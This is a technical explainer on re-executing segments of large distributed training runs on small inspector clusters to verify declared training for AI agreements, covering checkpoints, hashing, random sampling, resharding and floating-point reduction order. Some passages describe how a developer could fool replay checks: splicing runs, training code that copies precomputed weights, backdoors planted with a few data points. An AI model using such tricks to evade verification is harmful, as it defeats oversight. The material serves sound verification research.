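# Re-executing segments of massively parallel training runs on smaller inspector clusters

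## What does an inspector do when it replays part of a training run?

An inspector replays part of a training run to check how a developer made an AI model. During training, the developer saves the state of the computation at intervals, as checkpoints. The inspector later loads one checkpoint, repeats the work that followed it, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Researchers have proposed such checks for customers who want to know that a contractor did the agreed training, and for laws or treaties that would restrict what developers may train.

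In a replay, an inspector repeats a segment of a declared training run and compares the results with the developer's record. A declared run is one whose code, data, settings and checkpoints the developer has recorded, or has committed to in a form that it cannot later change. A segment is a consecutive series of training steps between two recorded states. Developers train large models on thousands of accelerators (chips such as GPUs and TPUs), but the inspector cluster, which runs the replay, will usually be far smaller, so the inspector has to divide the work differently. This changes the order in which the accelerators add numbers. Because they round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the replay may fail to match the record even if the developer and the inspector have both been honest.

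### One training step

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic, mostly multiplication by large tables of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts these weights in many small steps. For a language model, each step begins with a forward pass, which runs a batch of text through the layers to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). A loss function combines the prediction errors into one number, the loss. The backward pass then goes back through the layers to compute the gradient, which is how steeply the loss rises or falls as each weight changes. A large batch seldom fits into memory at once, so it goes through in portions called microbatches, and the step adds their gradients together. Finally, the optimizer uses the summed gradient to update the weights.

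*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey of verification methods, puts the step into two equations, which in slightly simplified notation are:

gᵢ = ∇L(f(Wᵢ, Xᵢ))

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ)

Here Wᵢ stands for the weights before step i, Xᵢ for the batch, f for the forward pass, L for the loss, gᵢ for the gradient and u for the optimizer's rule. The rule uses earlier gradients as well as the latest one. Adam, a common optimizer, does this by keeping two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. An inspector therefore needs the correct averages as well as the correct weights to compute the next step correctly.

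A replay therefore has to start from the whole training state, meaning everything that affects later steps. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) includes the weights, both of Adam's averages, the state of the random-number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule, the step counters and the position in the data. The data position itself has several parts. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) published a 1.6-billion-weight language model along with everything needed to check its training. Its record of the data position holds the number of documents consumed from each source, the number of passes through each source, the exact state of the generator that mixes the sources, and a partly filled buffer of text.

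### From commitment to comparison

The order of events protects the inspector against a forged record. Xia and colleagues designed a full procedure for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and ran a prototype on a model with 7 billion weights. Before training, the two sides use hashes to fix the settings, the base model and the dataset. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash, so a party can commit to data without showing them. During training, the developer hashes a record of every step and stores the complete training state at regular intervals. At the end, it seals the whole series. The steps that the inspector will check are drawn at random only after the series is sealed.

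A developer who knew in advance which steps would be drawn could do those steps honestly and invent the rest. *SciCheck* (2026) therefore takes its randomness from something that does not yet exist when the developer makes its commitment, such as the hash of the next block on a public ledger. The draw takes place after each epoch (one pass through the data), and the developer then deletes the segments that were not drawn. This saves a lot of disk space because a large model's checkpoints are big.

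To replay part of a training run, the inspector loads the nearest checkpoint before the chosen step and confirms that the checkpoint and the data match their hashes. It then runs the declared code on the declared batches in the declared order and compares the end state with the record. If there is a checkpoint every 50 steps, a check of step 149 starts from the state after step 100 and takes 49 steps.

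How much a handful of replays can prove depends on how widespread the cheating is. If k of a run's N steps are false and the inspector draws s steps at random, the chance of drawing at least one false step is

1 − C(N − k, s) / C(N, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s things from n. For a run of 200 steps and a draw of ten, Xia and colleagues get 5% if one step is false and about 41% if ten are. In long runs the share of false segments matters much more than the length. If a developer falsified one segment in a hundred, roughly 230 random draws give a 90% chance of hitting one, whether the run has ten thousand segments or a million. This is what makes a small inspector cluster worth having at all.

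By the same arithmetic, sampling is unlikely to catch rare violations. Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behavior triggered by a chosen input, and that sampling could easily miss them. They propose having many independent auditors replay single steps until together they have covered the run.

### The proposals for compute governance

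*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) describes hashing checkpoints and letting a verifier choose which transitions between them to recompute. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, applied selective recomputation to compute governance, which tries to make rules on AI enforceable through the chips that AI needs. In Shavit's design, data-center chips log hashed snapshots of the weights in their memory at random moments. The developer must account for each snapshot with a training transcript, which consists of the settings, the data in order and the intermediate checkpoints. Once the inspector has confirmed a transcript, it can examine whatever the rule concerns, such as the total computation or whether the data included code for cyberattacks.

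Shavit gives four reasons against re-running everything. Developers would not hand over their data and weights. Re-running would take as much compute as all the original runs. Hardware noise makes the weights diverge even when the same updates are repeated. Finally, a developer might construct a false transcript that ends at the right weights. Shavit therefore borrows from Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 scheme by Jia and colleagues for proving who trained a model. The inspector repeats only selected segments and accepts a segment if the distance between the resulting weights and the recorded ones is below a small threshold.

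The replay runs on a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection or permanent storage, to protect the developer's secrets. The developer supplies the data to the cluster, which checks them against the hashes, replays the segment, and reports only pass or fail.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe the same arrangement, calling it "partial re-running" by an outside party "with much less compute". They estimated that developers could keep registries of training transcripts within a year, that partial re-running would take one to five years to develop, and that the mutually trusted data center would take one to six. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still lists re-running on mutually trusted hardware as an option, and a "mutually verified data center" is central to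 one of the schemes in *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues.

MIRI researchers differ on whether rival states would trust the same chips. Cankaya's working draft, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, urges the field to give that aim very low priority, since nobody has an accepted method for proving that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. Each side would instead bring its own devices to replay the same work separately, and a result would leave the room only if the devices agreed. Exact arithmetic matters more under this plan, because two untampered devices that round differently would produce a dispute. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot recomputation system on a rack of NVIDIA H200 accelerators, though its checking method, DiFR, is for the use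 of finished models rather than for training.

A developer could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method, to show that it did a computation without revealing the inputs. Shavit considered such proofs too inefficient for long training runs, but Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026) take the opposite view in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* distinguishes two claims about a declared training run. Faithfulness means that the declared code and data do lead from one checkpoint to the next. Uniqueness means that nobody could feasibly have produced the declaration except by doing the declared run. A passed replay is direct evidence only of faithfulness. For example, a developer could submit "training" code that reads precomputed weights out of the data and copies them into place, and a replay of that code would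 match perfectly. A developer could also join segments of different runs, leaving a discrepancy only at the joins, which a random draw would rarely select. The survey recommends further tests against such tricks, including a check that the code really has the form of the two equations above and a requirement that the initial weights and the data order come from verifiable randomness.

### Why the inspector has fewer accelerators

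Partly this is a matter of money. Shavit expects developers to accept an overhead of 1% on their computing bill far more readily than one of 20%, and Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%. An inspector that replays one step in a hundred, and takes as long over the audit as the developer took over the run, needs about a hundredth of the developer's accelerators if they work equally efficiently. (Whether the model fits into their memory is a separate matter.)

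Security is another reason to keep the inspector's cluster small. Both sides have to inspect, guard and isolate every machine in a trusted cluster, and Shavit suggests that each type of chip may need its own cluster. It would also be strange to build a second facility as large as the developer's for a treaty meant to restrain large-scale training.

### How a large run divides its work

In a distributed run, each accelerator usually hosts one numbered worker process, called a rank. Developers can divide the work among ranks in several ways, and large runs combine them.

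In data parallelism, each group of ranks holds a complete copy of the model, called a model replica, and processes a different part of the batch. With four replicas and a batch of 1,024 text sequences, each replica processes 256 sequences, and the ranks sum the four gradients before updating the weights.

Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix multiplication across accelerators. For example, each of two accelerators can hold half of the weight matrix and multiply it by the matching half of the inputs. Each then has a partial sum for every output, and they add their partial sums to get the full outputs.

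Pipeline parallelism splits a model into groups of consecutive layers, called stages, and places each stage on different accelerators. If an 80-layer model is split into four stages, the first stage holds layers 1 to 20. It passes its output for one microbatch to the second stage, then starts the next microbatch while the second stage processes that output.

Context parallelism splits a long input across ranks. With four ranks, each gets 25,000 tokens of a 100,000-token document. The ranks have to exchange intermediate results because a language model's attention layers let each token use information from earlier tokens.

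Expert parallelism is used in mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many subnetworks ("experts") and a router sends each token to only a few of them. If eight accelerators each hold eight of a layer's 64 experts, tokens go to the accelerators that hold their experts, and the results come back.

In sharded data parallelism, each rank processes its own share of the batch, as in ordinary data parallelism, but stores only part of each layer's weights and optimizer values. With four ranks, for example, each stores a quarter of every layer. Just before computing layer 10, each rank gathers the other three quarters of that layer's weights, and it discards them afterwards.

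A run might split matrices 8 ways and layers into 16 stages, so that each model replica uses 128 accelerators. With 64 replicas, the run would use 8,192 accelerators. The parallel layout is the way work is divided among and within accelerators, to the extent that this determines the order of additions.

The ranks exchange data through collectives, which are operations that involve every rank in a group. The table shows the main ones for two ranks, A and B.

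| Collective | Before | After | Adds numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-reduce | A: (1, 2); B: (10, 20) | A and B: (11, 22) | Yes |
| Reduce-scatter | A: (1, 2); B: (10, 20) | A: 11; B: 22 | Yes |
| All-gather | A: 1; B: 20 | A and B: (1, 20) | No |
| All-to-all | A: (1, 2); B: (10, 20) | A: (1, 10); B: (2, 20) | No |

Data parallelism typically uses all-reduce to sum gradients. Sharded data parallelism uses all-gather to assemble a layer and reduce-scatter to give each rank the summed gradient for its own portion. Expert parallelism uses all-to-all to send tokens between ranks. All-gather and all-to-all only move numbers, so they don't change any bits. When three or more ranks take part in an all-reduce or reduce-scatter, the result can depend on which two numbers are added first.

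### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional and very large numbers in floating point, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format has 24 binary digits of precision, so it can represent every whole number up to 2^24 (16,777,216), but only every second one just above that.

Suppose three ranks hold 2^24, 1 and 1 in 32-bit floating point, and an all-reduce adds them from left to right. The exact result of the first addition is 16,777,217, which lies halfway between two numbers the format can represent, and the standard rule for ties rounds it down to 16,777,216. The second addition rounds the same way, so the total is 16,777,216. If the all-reduce adds the two 1s first, the total is 2^24 + 2, or 16,777,218. Neither calculation contains a mistake. Floating-point addition is not associative, which means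 that the grouping of the terms can change the result.

The result therefore depends partly on the reduction order, which is the order and grouping in which a sum's terms are added. In actual training, most of the differences this causes affect only the last few bits of a number. But one step contains an enormous number of sums, both inside matrix multiplications and between ranks, and every later step starts from their results.

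### Kinds of sameness

Run-to-run determinism means getting the same bits every time on the same hardware, software and layout. Even a single accelerator can lack it, because thousands of threads may add to one total in whatever order they finish. CUB, NVIDIA's library of basic parallel operations, has a setting that allows any order for speed. Its default setting combines the numbers in a fixed tree, which gives the same bits on every run on the same GPU.

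Layout invariance means getting the same bits whatever the parallel layout. Run-to-run determinism does not guarantee it. A cluster with 64 replicas and a cluster with eight may each reproduce their own gradient sum exactly on every run, but the two sums can still differ. An inspector with fewer accelerators than the original cluster therefore needs layout invariance, unless it can reproduce the original order of additions in some other way.

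Getting the same results on different types of chip requires more than fixing the reduction order. Donaghy and colleagues list other causes of disagreement. Some hardware computes a × b + c in one operation that rounds once, and some in two operations that round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers very close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different platforms' random-number generators also produce different numbers from the same seed. CUB has a setting that makes a sum come out the same on different NVIDIA GPUs, but it takes 20% to 30% longer on large arrays. The setting only covers a sum computed on a single GPU. If half of the numbers are on another accelerator, each half is summed and rounded separately before the totals are added, so the result again depends on the layout.

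The inspector also has to decide what counts as agreement. A bitwise match requires every bit of the compared values to be equal. The two sides can check this by comparing hashes, and they have no tolerance to dispute. Xia and colleagues achieved a bitwise match over 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights. It is harder to achieve in large optimized runs. *OVIG* (2026) warns that the techniques that make replay reproducible can raise costs or change the training environment.

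Alternatively, the inspector can accept a match within a tolerance, as in Shavit's threshold. *SciCheck* uses a relative version, dividing the gap between the two end states by the distance the weights moved during the segment. The inspector needs the recorded numbers for this comparison rather than their hashes, because two states that differ in a single bit have unrelated hashes. The two sides must also agree beforehand on how large a difference rounding can explain, and any smaller deviation will pass.

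## Can a small cluster load and finish work that was divided among thousands of accelerators?

A small cluster can load and finish the work if it has enough memory for the training state and the inspector can wait. It can run in sequence the work that the original cluster ran in parallel, and existing software can rearrange the saved files to fit the smaller cluster. Dividing the work differently changes the order of additions, so a completed replay may not match the original bit for bit.

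Suppose the run on 8,192 accelerators from the earlier example, with 64 replicas of 128 accelerators each, trains a dense model with 400 billion parameters (weights). Every token uses all the weights in a dense model, unlike in a mixture-of-experts model. Each step takes 10 seconds. The run is hypothetical, but *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a very similar one at the Chinese company ByteDance. That run trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 accelerators, with 70 replicas and the same splits within each replica (matrices 8 ways, layers 16 ways). The inspector has 128 accelerators, enough for one replica.

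### Memory for one replica

During training, a replica stores five numbers for each parameter. Some are in bfloat16, a 2-byte format with 8 bits of precision, and the others are in a 4-byte format with 24 bits of precision.

| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Weight for the forward and backward passes (bfloat16) | 2 |
| Gradient (bfloat16) | 2 |
| Precise copy of the weight, which the optimizer updates (32-bit) | 4 |
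| Adam's running average of the gradient (32-bit) | 4 |
| Adam's running average of the squared gradient (32-bit) | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

At 16 bytes a parameter, the training state takes 6.4 terabytes (TB), or 50 gigabytes (GB) on each of the 128 accelerators.

Many developers add up gradients in 32-bit format, which raises the total to 18 bytes per parameter. At that rate, the 400-billion-parameter example would need 7.2 TB, or 56 GB per accelerator. Lecture slides by Narayanan use the same rate and give 6,120 GB for Nemotron-4 340B. DeepSeek-V3 used bfloat16 for Adam's averages, so the figures in *Memory*, a case study of that model, add up to only 14 bytes per parameter.

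Each of the inspector's accelerators may need far more memory than each of the developer's did. Replicas can split the precise weights and Adam's averages among themselves instead of each storing a full copy. NVIDIA's *Distributed Optimizer* gives the memory required as 6 + 12/d bytes per parameter for d replicas, and NVIDIA's *Theoretical Memory Estimator* uses the same formula. With 64 replicas, this comes to about 19 GB per accelerator. An inspector running a single replica cannot split this data, so each accelerator needs the full 56 GB.

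Each accelerator must also store activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. Their size depends on the model's shape. Suppose the model has 128 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, and that each microbatch is one sequence of 4,096 tokens. According to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022), a layer's activations take

34 × s × b × h / t bytes

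per accelerator, where s is the sequence length, b the number of sequences in a microbatch, h the layer's width and t the number of accelerators that share each matrix. This gives 0.29 GB per layer and 2.3 GB for the eight layers of one pipeline stage. The first stage may have to hold 16 microbatches at once, because a microbatch passes through all 16 stages before its backward pass returns to the first. That adds about 37 GB to the 50 GB of training state. The total of 87 GB fits on an NVIDIA H200, which has 141 GB, but not on an accelerator with 80 GB.

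The formula already assumes selective recomputation, in which the accelerators discard some bulky activations and compute them again during the backward pass. For GPT-3, this reduced activation memory by 70% and increased arithmetic by 2.7%. With full recomputation, the accelerators keep only the input to each layer and recompute the rest. In the example, this reduces the stored activations to 17 GB and the total to 67 GB, plus working space for one layer, so the replica would fit on 80 GB accelerators.

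### Time for each step

One replica that does the work of 64 replicas one after another needs up to 640 seconds for a step that originally took 10, so a segment of 100 steps takes up to about 18 hours. The total computation is the same on either cluster, roughly 2,300 accelerator-hours.

The inspector can often beat this figure because part of the original 10 seconds was idle time. In a 16-stage pipeline, the last stage waits at the start while the first microbatch passes through the 15 stages before it, and the first stage waits at the end while the last microbatch's backward pass returns. Suppose each replica processes 32 microbatches per step. With a simple schedule, the step lasts as long as one stage takes to process 32 + 15 = 47 microbatches, and each stage is idle for 15 of those 47 periods. An inspector that sends all 64 × 32 = 2,048 microbatches through in one stream fills and empties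 the pipeline only once, so the step takes 2,063 periods instead of 64 × 47 = 3,008, or 439 seconds instead of 640. The saving is smaller if the original run used an interleaved schedule, as large runs often do, because giving each accelerator several separate groups of layers already reduces idle time.

Full recomputation has the opposite effect. It doubles the time for the forward pass, as *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024) notes. The backward pass takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so the whole step takes about a third longer. (If the developer already used full recomputation, the original 10 seconds include this cost.)

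| How 128 accelerators do the work | Seconds per step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 64 separate turns | 640 | 18 hours |
| 64 separate turns, full recomputation | 853 | 24 hours |
| One continuous stream | 439 | 12 hours |
| One continuous stream, full recomputation | 585 | 16 hours |

### Fewer accelerators than one replica

An inspector can use fewer than 128 accelerators by offloading part of the training state to host memory, the ordinary memory attached to a server's processors. The forward and backward passes need only the bfloat16 weights and gradients, which take 4 of the 16 bytes per parameter. For the example model, these come to 1.6 TB, or 100 GB on each of 16 H200s. The other 4.8 TB can be kept in the host memory of two servers, since an H200 server commonly has 2 to 4 TB.

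Offloading adds little time here. Once per step, each accelerator sends 50 GB of gradients to host memory and gets 50 GB of new weights back. At 26 GB per second, each transfer takes about two seconds, whereas computing the step on 16 accelerators takes up to 5,120 seconds. A 100-step segment would take about six days, or eight with full recomputation.

*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained models of up to 120 billion parameters on a single H200 GPU with 1.5 TB of host memory. The system keeps the entire training state in host memory and copies one layer's weights at a time to the GPU, which computes that layer and then discards the weights, saving activations only at intervals. During the backward pass, the system brings the weights back, recomputes the missing activations and sends each layer's gradients to host memory, where the CPU performs the Adam update. The next layer's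 weights arrive while the GPU is still computing the current layer. Without this overlap, speed fell from 266 to 183 trillion operations per second.

The limit is then host memory. *Horizon-LM* (2026), which describes a similar design, puts the minimum at 1.2 TB for 100 billion parameters and 3.6 TB for 300 billion. Both systems need 12 bytes per parameter because they keep no separate 32-bit copy of the weights. To replay a run that did keep one, the inspector would have to store it too, which would raise the example's requirement to 6.4 TB, more than most servers have.

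Time is a harder limit. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and each step in the example processes 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, or 8.4 million tokens. One accelerator running at 250 trillion operations per second, the rate Yuan and colleagues sustained with a 32-billion-parameter model, would need 22 hours for one step and about three months for 100 steps. It could check a few individual steps, but only if the developer had saved the training state just before each one.

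### Fitting the checkpoint to the new cluster

In most large runs, each rank saves the pieces of the training state that it holds, so the files follow the original layout. A cluster with another layout needs them in other pieces. Resharding regroups them in four steps:

1. For each saved piece, the software looks up which tensor it belongs to and where. (A tensor is an array of numbers, such as a weight matrix.)
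2. It works out which part of each tensor every new rank needs.
3. It finds the saved pieces that overlap with that part.
4. It copies the overlapping numbers to the new rank.

Suppose eight ranks each saved 2,048 columns of a matrix with 16,384 columns. The third rank saved columns 4,096 to 6,143, counting from zero, and the fourth saved columns 6,144 to 8,191. If the inspector splits the matrix four ways, its second rank needs columns 4,096 to 8,191, so the software joins those two pieces. If the inspector splits it 16 ways, each new rank gets half of an old piece.

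Some systems first convert the whole checkpoint into a form that doesn't depend on how the work was divided. In *Universal Checkpointing*, Lian, Jacobs and colleagues (2024) added such a converter to DeepSpeed, Microsoft's training library. For each parameter tensor, it writes one file for the 32-bit weights and one for each of Adam's two averages. The files contain no information about ranks, so any layout can load them. The converter also removes padding, the filler that makes a tensor divide evenly. For example, three ranks cannot share 1,024 numbers equally, so the training software adds two and gives each rank 342. The converter joins the three pieces and removes the two extra numbers, so two new ranks can take 512 each.

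Saving, converting and loading a trillion-parameter model on 128 servers took 4.1 minutes in total. The developers of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, needed the converter in July 2022, when their allocation of 48 servers expired and the replacement cluster had only 24. They continued training on the smaller cluster.

ByteCheckpoint reshards a checkpoint as it loads, without a separate conversion stage. Each rank reads an index that gives every saved piece's position in its tensor and in the files, then lists the parts it needs. One rank collects these lists, removes duplicate reads and sends back a final plan. The ranks then read the files, exchange pieces and wait for one another to finish. For the 405-billion-parameter run, Wan and colleagues report that saving a checkpoint took 51 seconds and paused training for 0.59 seconds, while loading one into an unchanged layout took 129 seconds.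 Moving a 70-billion-parameter model from 4,800 accelerators to 2,400 took 116 seconds. Resharding is routine at ByteDance, where staff did it 1,870 times in six months for resuming interrupted pretraining alone.

*Distributed Checkpoint* (2022) builds the same method into PyTorch, the most widely used training framework. Each rank reads only the data it needs. PyTorch does not guarantee that a new version can load an old version's checkpoints, so the inspector should keep the developer's software as well as its files.

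The developer's choice of file format can also prevent a smaller cluster from loading a checkpoint. NVIDIA's *dist_checkpointing package*, part of the Megatron training library, by default saves optimizer values in a fast format that can be loaded only if the model is split the same way. A slower format allows the split to change. In the example, an inspector could reduce the number of replicas without the slower format by keeping the 8-way and 16-way splits, but would probably need it to go below 128 accelerators. Current versions of Megatron also cannot directly load optimizer values saved by older versions. NVIDIA suggests converting them with a dummy training job that saves and exits after one step. An inspector who did this would have to make sure the job had not also trained the model for a step.

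### When rearranging loses information

Joining and cutting tensors copies their numbers without changing any bits, but it does change the files and their hashes. The inspector must therefore check the developer's hashes before resharding. After the replay, the inspector must either cut the end state back into the original pieces or compare hashes of whole tensors, which do not depend on the layout.

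Published tests of resharding are less strict than a bit-for-bit comparison. Wan and colleagues showed identical losses when a 175-billion-parameter run resumed on the same layout. When the layout changed, their tests and those of Lian and colleagues mainly showed that the loss curves continued smoothly. A plotted curve would not reveal a lost final bit, though the copying itself gives no reason to expect one.

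Saving only the bfloat16 weights loses information. Between 1 and 2, neighboring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.008 apart, so a 32-bit weight of 1.003 rounds to 1. An inspector who starts from the rounded copy has lost the 0.003 that earlier updates had built up. Converting from bfloat16 to 32-bit loses nothing, because every bfloat16 number has an exact 32-bit equivalent. The training software makes new bfloat16 weights from the 32-bit ones after every update.

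Shared scales can cause a similar loss. Some very short number formats store each piece of a tensor as small whole numbers with one shared scale. Suppose one piece has a scale of 0.01 and stores 0.37 as 37, while its neighbor has a scale of 0.1. If the software joins them under the larger scale, 37 becomes 4, which stands for 0.4. The software can avoid this by keeping each piece's original numbers and scale.

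Removing padding is harmless if the extra numbers are only filler. But if a developer pads the model's vocabulary with unused entries so that it divides evenly, and the loss function includes those entries, removing them changes the loss.

The conversion software sometimes averages or discards values. When several accelerators have updated their copies of a parameter independently, Universal Checkpointing averages the copies, which loses the separate values. When all copies should be identical, it keeps only the first, so the converted record would not show any difference between them.

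Mistakes in checkpoint software can be small and hard to notice. Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that affected the training of two models, the larger with 226 billion parameters. The checkpoint software had changed the number format of two optimizer settings that control how quickly old gradients lose influence on the running averages. One rank had the settings in 64-bit format and all the others had them in 32-bit. A value such as 0.9 has no exact binary form, so the two versions differed slightly, and the replicas' weights began to diverge. Poolside found the error because it regularly compared hashes of the weights across replicas.

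### What a checkpoint must contain

A checkpoint that is enough to run a model may be useless for a replay, which needs the complete training state. The list below is based mostly on what ByteCheckpoint and DeepSpeed store in their files.

| Item | Why the next step needs it | On a smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit weights | The optimizer adds each update to them | The software regroups them |
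| Adam's two averages | They determine the update | The software regroups them |
| Step count and learning-rate schedule | They affect the size of the update | Every rank gets a copy |
| Loss scale, in some 16-bit runs | It keeps small gradients from rounding to zero, and its value can change during training | Every rank gets a copy |
| Random-number states | They decide, for example, which values dropout sets to zero | The inspector keeps each original rank's state |
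| Data position and partly filled text buffers | They decide which tokens come next | The software splits or merges them, or the inspector uses recorded batches |

The checkpoint can leave out the gradients, because each step computes new ones. It can also leave out the bfloat16 weights, because the software can recreate them from the 32-bit weights. This leaves 12 bytes per parameter, so a checkpoint of the example run takes 4.8 TB.

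If the original ranks had different random-number states, the inspector has to load each rank's state when it does that rank's work. Unlike two halves of a matrix, two generators can't be combined into one that produces both sequences.

The position in the training data is often the hardest item to restore. ByteCheckpoint's data loader collects texts of different lengths in a buffer until it has enough tokens for a batch. When the number of replicas changes, the software splits or merges the buffers so that training neither skips nor repeats any text. This is enough to continue a run, but a replay must also use the same sequences in each step as the original run.

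MosaicML's *Elastic Determinism* describes a data loader that keeps the data in the same order when the number of accelerators changes. The total batch must stay the same size and divide evenly among the accelerators. The user must also set the number of "canonical nodes", the groups into which the loader sorts the data, to its original value. The default is the number of servers in the first run, which for the developer in the example was 1,024, with eight accelerators each. An inspector who started a new job on 16 servers without setting this number to 1,024 would get the data in a different order.

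Poolside's ranks received their data from a central service that mixed many sources during training, so the files on the training machines alone would not determine the next batch. A simple remedy is to record the batches. At 4 bytes per token, the example's 8.4 million tokens per step take 34 MB, so a hundred steps take 3.4 GB, less than a thousandth of the size of one checkpoint.

### Checkpoint interval and the shortest replay

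If the inspector compares full states at both ends of a segment, the shortest replay is one checkpoint interval. More frequent checkpoints shorten each replay but take more storage. The table shows this tradeoff for the example run, assuming the run lasts 100 days and the inspector's 128 accelerators take 640 seconds per step. The last column covers the 230 random draws from the earlier example, in which one segment in a hundred is false.

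| Steps between checkpoints | Time between checkpoints | Total storage | Replay of one segment | Replay of 230 segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 seconds | 415 petabytes | 1.8 hours | 17 days |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 41 petabytes | 18 hours | 170 days |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 4.1 petabytes | 7.4 days | 4.7 years |

An interval of 100 steps, which OPEN-1B also used, looks workable for a large developer. But an inspector with a single replica would need longer to make 230 checks than the developer needed for the run. With two replicas, it would finish the checks in 85 days.

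At ByteDance's speed of 51 seconds per checkpoint, a developer could just about save one every ten steps. Keeping them all would be much harder, since ByteDance's whole storage system holds hundreds of petabytes. ByteDance does keep its checkpoints to trace problems later, and moves older ones to cheaper disks. Deleting undrawn segments, as in *SciCheck*, would reduce the total stored. Slow storage further limits how often a developer can save checkpoints. Lian and colleagues calculate that saving a 530-billion-parameter model's checkpoint takes 42 minutes over a 20-gigabit-per-second connection. At that speed, the example's checkpoint would take 32 minutes, nearly twice the 17 minutes between checkpoints.

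Short intervals save the inspector much more compute when the developer's false steps form long blocks than when they are isolated and scattered through the run. With long blocks, a short segment is about as likely as a long one to contain a false step, and it takes much less compute to replay. With scattered steps, a longer segment is more likely to contain one, which offsets much of the saving.

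The developer can also record a hash of the training state after every step, which takes almost no storage. If the replay should match the original bit for bit, the inspector can stop at the first step whose hash differs, or right after the step it wants to check. With a full checkpoint every 100 steps, checking one randomly chosen step still takes about 50 steps of replay on average, or nine hours on the inspector's 128 accelerators.

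## What changes in the arithmetic when the work is divided differently?

Each kind of parallelism splits certain sums into parts, which the accelerators compute separately and then add together. A smaller cluster splits the sums in different places, which can change the result, even for a sum of only four numbers.

### Three ways to add four numbers

Suppose the earlier example has a fourth rank, so that ranks A, B, C and D hold 2^24, 1, 1 and 1 in 32-bit floating point. The standard rule rounds each odd total here to the neighboring even number that is a multiple of four.

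| Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In sequence | 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24, and the next two additions do the same | 16,777,216 |
| In pairs | 2^24 + 1 rounds to 2^24; 1 + 1 = 2; these add up to 2^24 + 2 | 16,777,218 |
| Exact sum, rounded once | 2^24 + 3 rounds to 2^24 + 4 | 16,777,220 |

The true total, 16,777,219, is missing because the format cannot represent it. Only the last method gives the same result in every order, because the terms have only one exact sum and a fixed rule rounds it in only one way (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, *CertiSum*, 2026). Ordinary training software rounds after each addition, so its results depend on the layout.

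### Data parallelism and gradient accumulation

The gradient for a weight is a sum over all the tokens in a batch, which training software computes in stages. A matrix multiplication adds up the contributions of the tokens in one microbatch, each replica adds up the sums from its microbatches, and a collective operation adds the replicas' totals.

In the example run with 400 billion parameters, each of 64 replicas processes 32 microbatches per step. The original cluster therefore computes 64 subtotals of 32 terms each and then adds the subtotals. An inspector that sends all 2,048 microbatches through a single replica in one stream adds them to one running total instead. The four numbers above show the same effect on a small scale. Two replicas with two microbatches each would add them in pairs and get 16,777,218, while one replica with four microbatches would add them in sequence and get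 16,777,216. (The inspector could also keep the original subtotals apart, as a later section explains.)

The difference can be much larger if the running total is in bfloat16, which has only 8 bits of precision. Suppose every microbatch contributes exactly 1 to some weight's gradient. In the original run, each replica gets a subtotal of 32, and the 64 subtotals add up to 2,048 without rounding. The inspector's single total stops growing at 256, because 257 rounds back down to 256. With a 32-bit total, both clusters would get 2,048. Real gradients vary in size and sign, so the error would rarely be this large, but the single stream that saves the inspector time is risky when checking a run that accumulated its gradients in bfloat16.

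Changing the microbatch size also changes where the sum is split. If the inspector puts two sequences into each microbatch instead of one, the matrix multiplication adds the contributions of both sequences' tokens before the software rounds the result and adds it to the running total.

### Tensor parallelism

Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of products, one for each input. Whether tensor parallelism splits this sum depends on how it divides the weight matrix W. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare the two cases in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*.

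If each of two accelerators holds half of W's columns, each computes half of the outputs from start to finish:

XW = [XW₁  XW₂]

No accelerator needs another's partial sum. But if each accelerator holds half of W's rows, as in the earlier example of tensor parallelism, the two must add their partial sums:

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂

If the four products for one output are 2^24, 1, 1 and 1, a single accelerator that adds them in sequence gets 16,777,216, while two accelerators with a row split get 16,777,218.

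Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the outputs XW. The backward pass computes the gradient for the inputs, GWᵀ, by summing over the output features. A column split divides this sum across accelerators, whereas in the forward pass it is the row split that divides the sum. The backward pass computes the gradient for the weights, XᵀG, by summing over tokens, which neither split divides.

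| | Forward pass: XW | Gradient for inputs: GWᵀ | Gradient for weights: XᵀG |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sum runs over | inputs | outputs | tokens |
| With a column split | whole | split | whole |
| With a row split | split | whole | whole |

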